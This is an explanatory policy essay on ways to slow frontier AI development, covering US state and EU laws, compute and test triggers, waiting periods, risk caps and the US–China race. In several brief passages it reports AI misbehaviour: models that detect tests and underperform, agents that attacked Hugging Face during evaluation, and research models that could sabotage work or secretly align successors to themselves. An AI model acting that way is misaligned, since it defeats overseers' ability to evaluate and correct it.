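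In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof argues for saving the slowdown for a "critical window", a range of capability just below the dangerous level. He says safety work achieves the most there because researchers can experiment on models similar to the dangerous ones and get the most help from AI. If companies would normally take six months to cross the window, a six-month pause beforehand still leaves researchers only six months inside it. Halving the speed of progress through the window gives them 12 months.

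An early pause can even shorten the time in the window if companies rush afterwards, using chips that piled up during the pause. But it also gives researchers extra time with earlier models. In Gan's basic scenario, that time is highly valuable because what researchers learn in it protects every later model equally well. felipecalerof thinks early work achieves much less. They disagree mostly about how long safety knowledge lasts, and better evidence on that would help a lot in deciding when to slow down.

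Regulators could also let companies build up to a set level of capability and then hold them there. This gives researchers better models to study, but it exposes people to those models' risks throughout the hold. Felipecalerof suggests slowing down as models approach that level, perhaps pausing there, and letting capability rise again once researchers have little left to learn at that level. He also warns that staying there without doing useful work could do harm, because it gives thieves longer to steal a model.

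A law that takes effect on a fixed date, whatever models can do by then, suits some of these plans better than others. It suits people who want to slow down now, as long as safety research continues and the law's end doesn't set off a rush. For people who want to save the slowdown for the window, the end date matters more than the start. A one-year limit that expires before the window may use up public patience and leave a stock of unused chips, but a limit that lasts through the window gives researchers more time when they most need it. A fixed date is least suitable for holding AI at a set level, because models on that date might be too weak to teach researchers much or already too dangerous to keep using.

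Data-centre limits like the Texas pause also take a long time to affect frontier models. A legislature that wants to save the slowdown until models become dangerous can't do so by halting data centres at that point, because companies would already have the chips they needed. It would have to limit how they used those chips, for example with felipecalerof's cap on research compute, which officials could tighten or loosen as evidence came in. A halt that began today might reduce the supply of chips at the right time, but only if legislators had guessed correctly when dangerous models would arrive.

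## Can a law find the most dangerous capabilities?

Legislators who halt data centres have to guess when dangerous models will arrive. With a targeted rule they don't have to guess, but the rule helps only if officials can recognise a dangerous model in time.

Gan's example of a year's pause gives a rough idea of how well a targeted rule would have to work. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the pause removes about 63 per cent of the total hazard. At half that productivity it removes 39 per cent, and at a quarter 21 per cent. A targeted rule that removed a larger share would protect people better than the pause, probably with less delay. If safety research is weak, even a targeted rule that missed much of the hazard could be the better choice.

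### What triggers a targeted rule?

Most laws on frontier AI apply based on the compute used to train a model, the company's size, or test results.

Training compute is the easiest of these to check. A company knows roughly how much it will use before it starts, and inspectors can compare its figure with its chips and power bills. But more efficient models can fall below a legal threshold. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ calculations to train, the threshold in California. If algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, an equally capable model will need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. The compute needed may fall more slowly for small models, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains depend on scale.

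DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, was below both thresholds, yet DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token (a piece of a word), and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so the total was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A lower threshold would cover more such models, along with a growing number of harmless ones.

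A trigger based on company size spares students and small firms the paperwork, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 without selling anything. A size trigger also misses a small group that downloads a published model and retrains it to remove its safeguards.

Tests measure dangerous capabilities most directly, but they can understate them. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in every thousand attempts, testers who try 100 times have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no success. A company that then runs the model on that task 10,000 times should expect about ten successes. Models may also detect a test and underperform, and someone may later give a model tools that the testers didn't have. Testers can't check for dangers that nobody has thought of.

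According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. They say companies would carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval". This is a strong objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety, but a weaker one to treating a failed test as a reason to stop, since a test that misses many dangers can still catch some.

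A compulsory test before release can also come too late, as it would have for the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them. A model that automates AI research can do its most dangerous work inside the company that developed it, which might never release it.

These weaknesses multiply, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a compute trigger covers the models behind 90 per cent of the danger, tests catch 70 per cent of what it covers, and half of the danger arises before the tests. The rule then removes 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32 per cent, of the danger. That is better than a year's pause if safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, but worse if it is half as productive. Running the same tests before any internal use would raise the figure to 63 per cent, so the timing of a test can matter as much as its accuracy.

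### What do current laws stop?

The laws now in force, or about to be, mostly require companies to look for dangers and report them.

| Law | Models and companies covered | Main duties | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties on companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and model reports, and report serious incidents | None directly |
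| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | Similar, with most incident reports due within 72 hours | None directly |
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | General-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |

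SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses size to decide which companies must look for dangers and specifies which dangers they must look for. It covers the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

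The law also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of that risk. But California can't refuse permission to train or release a model. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer breaks its own published framework. A developer whose framework promised not to release a certain kind of model could therefore be fined for releasing one, unless it first changed the promise and published a justification.

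Zvi Mowshowitz thinks companies could easily game reports of this kind. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate scaling policy of its own, so a company can submit one document to the state and work from another. He would still require the reports, because those that companies have published voluntarily often contain embarrassing or alarming facts.

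New York came closer to a real prohibition. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul dropped that ban, brought the law close to California's, and added a state office to oversee developers. Illinois has its own frontier law, SB 315, so companies may have to comply with several states' laws at once. Amodei would let that continue, with federal law setting a minimum that states could exceed.

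The EU has much stronger powers. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, even if it falls below the compute threshold. This lets the law cover some capable models that were trained with less compute. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

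Even so, the EU mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. The Act's preamble excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company that kept a dangerous research model in a laboratory outside Europe could argue that it had put nothing on the European market. So none of these laws gives officials clear power to stop the work that Amodei and the AI Futures Project worry about most.

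### Blocking a model before anyone uses it

Amodei's own proposals moved in that direction during 2026. In June he called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Qualified outsiders would test the models, and a government agency could block or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* notes that he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they carry passengers.

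That comparison makes AI seem somewhat better understood than it is. Aviation officials have a century of crashes to learn from and know fairly well what makes a wing fail, but nobody knows as much about what makes a model act against its developers. The comparison does fit the legal principle well, because the manufacturer has to show that an aircraft is safe before anyone flies in it.

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation:

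- Companies assess the risks of a model.
- Independent testers and auditors check it.
- Evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with ever less human involvement.
- The pace of development depends on the progress of safety measures.

The first principle covers training and internal use as well as release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would run the compulsory tests. Under the fifth principle, officials could block the training or use of a model if its capabilities had passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. This would close the largest gap in the current laws, at least on paper.

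Much depends on how a bill defines those limits and that improvement. If a company decides whether its own safeguards have kept up, the principle adds little to SB 53. If an agency decides, it needs tests good enough to justify stopping a project worth billions, and staff who can defend the decision in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with much of the essay, doubts that Anthropic will fight for a strict version. He said the one federal bill its lobbyists had supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. By the time a harm is imminent, a company may already have used the model for months.

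### Slowing AI systems that build their successors

The speed limit doesn't rely on anyone detecting danger in a particular model. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The AI Futures Project's research-model lag is a stricter version, with a minimum model age of nine months.

Both rules target automated AI research, but they apply to every new frontier model whether or not it is dangerous. That makes them a compromise between a general slowdown and a rule based on tests. Another reason for the lag, according to AI Futures Project, is that it postpones the point at which AI systems involved in research could sabotage that research or secretly align the next model to themselves instead of to people.

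Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the waiting period to the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing would delay superintelligence by a year or two.

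Similarly, capability rises smoothly in Gan's formula for research speed, so a waiting period becomes a fixed lag between the best model and the one doing the research.

| Models allowed for AI research | Months to finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The newest | 18 | None |
| Two months old | 20.6 | 2.6 months |
| Nine months old | 25.6 | 7.6 months |
| Twenty-one months old | 30 | 12 months |
| None better than the one at the start | 30.1 | 12.1 months |

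The last row gives an upper limit on the delay. Even if companies could never use anything better than their first model for research, the scenario would end only about a year late, because their compute would keep growing and people would keep working. A rule of this kind can remove the speedup that comes from better AI researchers, but not the progress that would have happened without that speedup. A two-year delay would require restricting something else as well.

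Andrew Yoon, who runs research at the safety non-profit CivAI, complained that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that Amodei's policies would still let progress accelerate dramatically. The calculations support his view that the delay would be short. But even a two-month delay can be worthwhile, because it gives evaluators a chance to examine a model before it starts changing its successors, which is when its faults could do lasting damage.

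Enforcement would be difficult. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, when a company might use the same coding assistant to fix both its website and its training software. A company might also train many slightly improved models so that one was always just old enough to be permitted. This would help it little under a nine-month lag, since every model would still have to be nine months old, but it could make a short wait less effective by ensuring that the newest permitted model was never far behind.

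### Approving progress as well as stopping it

A targeted rule needs a way to let a company continue. Carlsmith calls this "green-lighting" and calls stopping dangerous work "red-lighting". He thinks people too often picture restraint as a single pause that lasts until someone has solved the problem, after which the race resumes as before. He would prefer standards that apply again at each new level of capability, and a realistic way for a company to meet them. A neutral outsider would have to certify that the company had met the standards, and continuing without the certificate would be illegal.

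He compares this to nuclear power and commercial flight, where companies have to make a detailed case that their product is safe. It seems reasonable to ask at least as much of a company that might kill everyone if its case is wrong. But he warns against standards so high that nobody can meet them, such as a formal proof of safety. Officials should approve the next step once further delay would do more harm than good. They may also have to adjust the standard if projects outside the rules are catching up.

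A halt on data-centre permits makes companies wait their turn for power whether their models are demonstrably safe or dangerous, so they gain nothing by improving safety. Under a rule with a clear path to approval, better safety research lets a company move sooner, which gives its investors a reason to fund that research.

AI Futures Project's risk cap uses the same incentive. In the group's example, no company could create more than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company might then choose a safer algorithm even if it was ten times less efficient, because that would lower its assessed risk. Its rivals would have reason to agree to do the same. Companies could also advance quickly where they had strong evidence of safety, and spend longer working with capable models that were safe to use.

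The group considers a well-run risk cap ideal, although two of its staff, Westover and Sheffield, deny that anyone can assess such risks reliably. The group admits that the assessments are subjective, which makes the cap more vulnerable than simpler rules to an incompetent or malicious government. It would therefore start with a pause, move to compute floors or a research-model lag, and introduce the cap once officials and assessors were ready.

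A cap of one per cent a month also allows more danger than it might seem. If three companies each stayed at the limit, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30 per cent over a year and about 60 per cent over 30 months. A government that adopted the cap should therefore also limit the total risk, or lower the monthly figure over time.

### Fixing the danger or fixing the delay

Even if the assessors could measure risk perfectly, the government would still face a choice because it doesn't know how productive safety research is. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar problem in pollution control in 1974. A tax fixes what a company pays for each tonne it emits but leaves its emissions uncertain, while a quota fixes the emissions but leaves the cost uncertain. The better choice depends on which error does more harm, and a quota is better when the damage from extra pollution rises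 steeply.

Gan applies this to AI. A risk cap fixes the monthly danger but lets the delay vary, since a company whose safety research goes badly has to wait longer. A fixed share of compute for capability research sets the dates in advance but lets the danger vary, because the speed of that research doesn't depend on how well the safety team is doing.

Gan sets the cap at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent each. At his usual figure for safety productivity, both this cap and his version of the compute floors cause a 12-month delay. The table below shows what happens if safety research is less productive. The full-speed risk is 75 per cent in every row. The delays and the last risk figure under the floors are Gan's, and the other risks follow from his formulas.

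| Safety productivity, compared with Gan's figure | Delay under the cap | Highest total risk the cap allows | Delay under the floors | Total risk under the floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 12 months | 77% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 88% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 97% | 12 months | 60% |

When safety research is weak, the cap's delay grows quickly, while under the floors the timetable stays the same and the risk rises. A monthly cap doesn't limit the total risk very tightly, because a longer delay means more months at up to the maximum. The figures in the third column are upper limits, and the actual risk can be far lower, but a cap that allows a 77 per cent risk doesn't guarantee any improvement on the 75 per cent risk at full speed. Gan suggests a budget for the total hazard instead, which would limit the probability directly.

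Data-centre limits are more like the floors than the cap. They impose a delay whose length doesn't depend on how safe the models are. The law succeeds if that delay happens to be long enough for safety researchers to finish their work, but it doesn't require companies to wait if the researchers need longer.

### Can a government promise both?

Politicians would like to promise that AI will stay below some level of danger and that the country won't fall more than a year behind schedule, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake it. Gan shows that his cap on danger and a 12-month limit on delay can be incompatible.

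1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model in his scenario would create a state hazard of 2.82 a month. This is about 57 times the cap.
2. Safety knowledge therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, or a little under six halvings. In the hazard equation, S has to reach the natural logarithm of 57, which is about 4.05.
3. If a company gives all its compute to safety research, it learns 2.74 times as fast as usual. At Gan's productivity figure, S then grows by 0.236 a month, so reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months.
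4. The company has 30 months, consisting of the 18 it would take at full speed and the 12 the government allows.
5. If safety research is less than 17.2 ÷ 30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan assumes, there isn't enough time.

No rule can get around this, because slowing or reordering the work doesn't produce knowledge faster than the maximum in the third step. A government can't honestly guarantee both promises unless it can rule out a productivity below 0.57 times Gan's figure, and at present it can't, because nobody has measured the productivity.

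A productivity above 0.57 isn't enough either, because a company that gives all its compute to safety never builds the final model. Gan describes a plan that works from 0.69 upwards. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then follows its original path a year late with an eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. At a productivity of 0.69, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, and lose 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. Gan doesn't know whether any plan would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

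Better evidence about safety research would make the promises much cheaper. If a government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as Gan's figure, the company could stop pure safety research after 7.5 months and go on serving customers for the rest of the time, losing only 4.1 per cent of five-year value. This is a strong practical reason to find ways of measuring what safety research achieves before anyone agrees on a law.

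The threshold of 0.57 depends on how dangerous the final model is compared with the cap. If the full-speed risk were 10 per cent instead of 75 and the cap stayed the same, the final model would be only about 4.4 times over the cap, and the threshold would fall to roughly 0.21. People who think the risk is moderate therefore have less reason to fear the conflict. The conflict gets worse if safety knowledge goes out of date. If half of that knowledge is lost by the time the final model is built, Gan's plan fails even at his full productivity figure.

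A legislature doesn't have to make both promises. It could decide in advance which one gives way. For example, it could let the delay grow beyond a year if assessors still find the danger too high. It could also choose fixed shares that never turn out very badly. In a companion paper, Gan looks for the shares with the smallest "worst regret". This is the largest gap between the risk those shares leave and the lowest risk the regulator could have achieved with fixed shares if it had known how safety research worked.

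### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is safe and knows less about it than the company does. People learn about the technology both by expanding it, which is risky because they can't undo the expansion, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits.

An example shows why the company and the regulator disagree. Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, using it brings society a benefit of 1 a year, and if it isn't, it does harm of 3 a year. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Over two years, starting immediately has an average value of 2 × (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3), or 0.4. If researchers will know after one year whether it is safe, waiting is worth 0.8 × 1, or 0.8, so society should wait. Now suppose the company receives all of the benefit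 but suffers only a third of the harm. For the company, starting immediately is worth 2 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 1.2, which is more than the 0.8 it would get by waiting, so it will want to start immediately.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far it would expand the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information, and forbids the company to go further. As evidence comes in, the limit rises or stays the same. In the example, it would be zero in the first year and would rise in the second only if the system proved safe. The company may go slower than the limit, and might do so if it privately learned of a danger.

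In their model, provably no other policy gives a better guarantee in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however unevenly it shares in the gains and harms. Under a further technical condition, this policy is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters for a temporary halt, because a government that has promised to lift it on a certain date may regret the promise when the date arrives. The result still holds if people can also make the technology safer over time, for example through safety research.

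The theorem doesn't give a government a way to find the right limit. The regulator also has to observe how far the technology has advanced and be able to stop the company completely at the limit, which current American laws don't allow. The model also assumes that a company never profits from a technology that harms society overall, though it may suffer less than everyone else. This assumption is plausible for extinction, which would kill the shareholders too, but much less plausible for a model that helps criminals while earning its developer large profits.

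Amodei's fifth principle is close to an adaptive limit if officials revise the thresholds as they learn. Fixed compute shares are less adaptive, though the AI Futures Project would adjust its floors in response to capability tests. A moratorium with a set end date is the least adaptive of the three, because it expires even if new evidence points to greater danger.

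## What if the law slows only some developers?

A national law slows only the developers who are within its reach and obey it. If those are the careful developers, someone less careful may build a dangerous model first, and the law will have increased the risk. People usually raise this objection about China. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". But a law can also favour some developers over others within one country.

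### Small firms and universities

Paperwork burdens small developers most, as it did under European privacy law. If a law added $5 million a year in compliance costs for anyone who trains AI models, it would take half the budget of a laboratory with $10 million, but only 0.01% of the budget of a company with $50 billion.

Legislators can avoid this by exempting small developers from the heaviest duties, as California does. The biggest companies must still comply, but Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls the main safety bills' requirements "relatively cheap asks".

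A shortage of data centres is harder to confine to large companies, because it affects everyone who rents chips. If rental prices doubled, a university group with a fixed grant could afford half as much compute. The group would work about 29 per cent more slowly, according to Gan's formula for research speed. A large company would pay nothing extra for chips it already owned.

American chip controls on China offer some evidence here, since they restrict an input regardless of what anyone builds with it. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance seem to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips, and will be first in line for the best Chinese ones. The outlook is much worse for smaller companies like DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make no profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Lin,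 in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who said the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all access to chips abroad.

These are mostly forecasts, because the latest American rule took effect only on 19 November 2026. China's small AI companies are also unusual because they are among the country's most advanced. For example, Chris McGuire called Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. In the United States, by contrast, the frontier developers are rich, so a chip shortage would be more likely to spare them and hurt other developers.

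There is little direct evidence about small American AI firms or university groups. If a broad law did drive many of them out, fewer outsiders could check the frontier companies' claims about safety. With fewer competitors, the remaining companies might find it easier to agree on restraint, but they would also hold more power.

### Careful companies

A law can help a careful company by slowing its rivals too. Carlsmith describes two things such a company can do alone. It can "burn a lead", spending the time it is ahead on safety, but only until the lead runs out. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research, but the companies still racing would continue to create the danger. Domestic regulation can slow all the companies in a country together. Carlsmith is more optimistic about this than about international restraint, though still fairly pessimistic overall.

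The advantage disappears if companies can evade the law. Suppose two companies have equal compute and equally good models, and a law requires both to halve the compute they use for capability research. One complies, but the other mislabels some of its research as work for customers and cuts the compute by only a fifth. By Gan's formula, the honest company's research slows to 71 per cent of its old speed and the dishonest company's to 89 per cent, so the dishonest company advances about 26 per cent faster.

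Data-centre limits are harder to evade in this way, because inspectors can see buildings and power lines. But the limits favour whichever company has already built the most, which may not be the most careful.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can run and change the model. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests of ability. It estimates that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

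The gap may be larger for some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack skills as of October 2026. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap, which is almost twice as large on private tests that developers can't prepare for.

If a law delays a closed model for a year while open developers continue at their usual speed, people may be able to download a similar model before the year is over. A law can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A government could stop its own companies from publishing weights, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

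### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In July 2026, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a British government estimate of four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The gap may now be widening again. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimate of up to nine months. It attributed the increase to Chinese developers losing access to some rented chips and American companies making their models harder to copy.

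The size of the lag matters less if Chinese developers depend on American progress, because an American slowdown would then slow them too. They use that progress partly through distillation, which Toner (2026) described to a Senate committee as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. It cites a report by Anthropic that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from the company's models in five months.

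Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation. But some evidence from China supports the analogy. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese press report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the leader but was unlikely to let a company overtake it.

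In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated how far behind China would be without any of this help.

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting chips that the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capability has risen with compute in the past, this should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.
2. The actual gap is six to seven months.
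3. The think-tank IFP used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distillation to estimate how much of the 13 months distillation recovers. Its answer was about 6.5 months, or half.
4. Without American work to follow, China would therefore be 13 to 14 months behind.

The step from compute to months is the weakest, because it assumes Chinese researchers are no better than American ones at saving compute. ChinaTalk defends this by arguing that companies with more chips can run more experiments, and that Chinese efficiency tricks soon spread to American companies. It also says 6.5 months probably understates the help China gets, because followers can buy training data and practice tasks for their models far more cheaply a few months later, and they hear about ideas that have already worked. The actual gap may also be larger, since Epoch AI dates models by their public release and American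 companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months for this.

### What would China do if America slowed down?

ChinaTalk concludes that if the United States limited inputs, such as compute or the use of AI in AI research, it would lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it. If a sixteenfold increase in compute (four doublings) is worth 13 months, as ChinaTalk's figures suggest, losing half of all American compute would set the United States back by a little over three months. Chinese developers would also have fewer new American advances to copy.

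Release delays would probably preserve American companies' lead over Chinese companies and might widen it. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. But the delay wouldn't slow the development of stronger models inside the American companies.

These conclusions depend on how much Chinese companies can still copy. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the defences last, the United States will have a larger lead, which it can use to work on safety. But a later American slowdown would do less to slow China, because Chinese companies would already be relying on their own research.

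A larger lead may not persuade American politicians to slow down, either. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how large the lead would need to be for the US to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that fear of losing to China makes people believe misleading evidence that China is about to catch up. If she is right, politicians could put off slowing down indefinitely because they want to get further ahead first.

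### How long can a halted leader stay ahead?

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that learns from it:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × gap

The gap is the difference in capability between the leader and the follower, and δ is the fraction of it that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less to learn from the leader each month.

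Suppose that the leader is 60 points ahead. The follower gains 2 points a month from its own research and, at first, 8 from the leader, so δ is 8 ÷ 60, or 0.133. At 10 points a month, it is six months behind. If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at the same speed, the gap closes as follows:

| Months since the leader halted | Gap | Follower's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
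| 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 35 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 2.0 |

The follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u is how much the follower learns from the leader divided by how much it gains from its own research when the leader halts. Here u is 4.

Gan's full model also lets compute grow and research speed up as models improve. But its six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgments that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, so the model doesn't provide evidence for them. In the model, both can hold only if about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Nobody has measured the real share, but if it were 41 per cent, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months, and if it were zero, in six months.

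A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead for much longer, as long as it progresses at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's scenario, keeping that pace takes less than 1 per cent of the leader's compute. But the leader would then be only barely ahead and have almost no time to react if the follower sped up.

### Rules that help at home and harm the world

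The follower can also cause a catastrophe, so a rule that makes the leader safer can make the world more dangerous. Gan tests several rules that bind only the leader while the follower races. The next table gives the chance of catastrophe. Except in the last column, the danger from both countries ends when either of them builds the final model. (Some totals differ by a point because of rounding.)

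| Rule for the leader | Caused by the leader | Caused by the follower | Total | Total if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with research compute moved to safety | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, with all compute for customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
| Compute floors (5% for capability research, 25% for safety) | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
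| Research-model lag | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |
| Risk cap | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |

Without a follower, the risk cap would lower the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent, and the research-model lag would lower it to 68 per cent. When a follower is racing, the risk cap raises the total risk from 80 to 97 per cent, and the lag raises it to 87 per cent. Both rules slow the leader most when its models are already very capable, which lets the follower nearly catch up. Two countries then have highly dangerous models at once, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period and lower the total to 41 per cent.

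Gan doesn't test a data-centre limit. Such a limit leaves a company further below its planned compute every month, so it slows the company more at the end than at the beginning. The cap and the lag have the same fault in a more severe form. An early pause avoids it, provided safety research continues.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for example by using its AI to defend against the other country's. If it can't, every rule in the table leaves a risk of at least 86 per cent (final column), because the follower eventually builds the same dangerous models with less safety knowledge.

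A law that slows one country is much more useful if that country publishes what it learns about safety during the delay. In Gan's model, with floors that leave 7.7 per cent of compute for capability research instead of 5, the total risk is 90 per cent if the follower's danger continues. It falls to 35 per cent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

### Would both countries rather slow down?

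People who favour racing often treat the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out this view with the following payoffs, where your own comes first:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| You race | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each side gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject these payoffs, arguing that racing makes several catastrophes more likely, including a war to stop the other side from winning, and that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser.

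Carlsmith thinks the contest may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the other does. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too, because winning lowers the risk and gives you more influence afterwards. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 50 per cent.

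Whether that is worth it depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world led by your own country is worth 1 and a world led by the rival is worth v. Suppose also that if neither country rushes and humanity survives, the result is worth the average of 1 and v. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5 and going slowly together is worth 0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2, so going slowly is better if v is more than about 0.11. Someone who thinks a world led by China would be almost as bad as extinction would still rush, but most other people who accepted Carlsmith's risks would not.

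Even in a stag hunt, each side cooperates only if it expects the other to. Carlsmith warns that assuming a rival will race can cause it to race. He also accepts that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever anyone else does. China's public response to Amodei's September essay was not encouraging. According to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the state-run China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at Trivium, thinks China takes AI risk seriously and plans a lot of regulation, but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

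The main benefit of an agreement would be a longer pause. In Gan's model, if the first country to finish ends the danger, a year's pause by both countries leaves a 27 per cent risk, barely less than the 29 per cent if only the leader pauses for a year. But the leader can't pause alone for more than a year without losing its lead. Together, the two countries could pause for two years, which would reduce the risk to 7 per cent.

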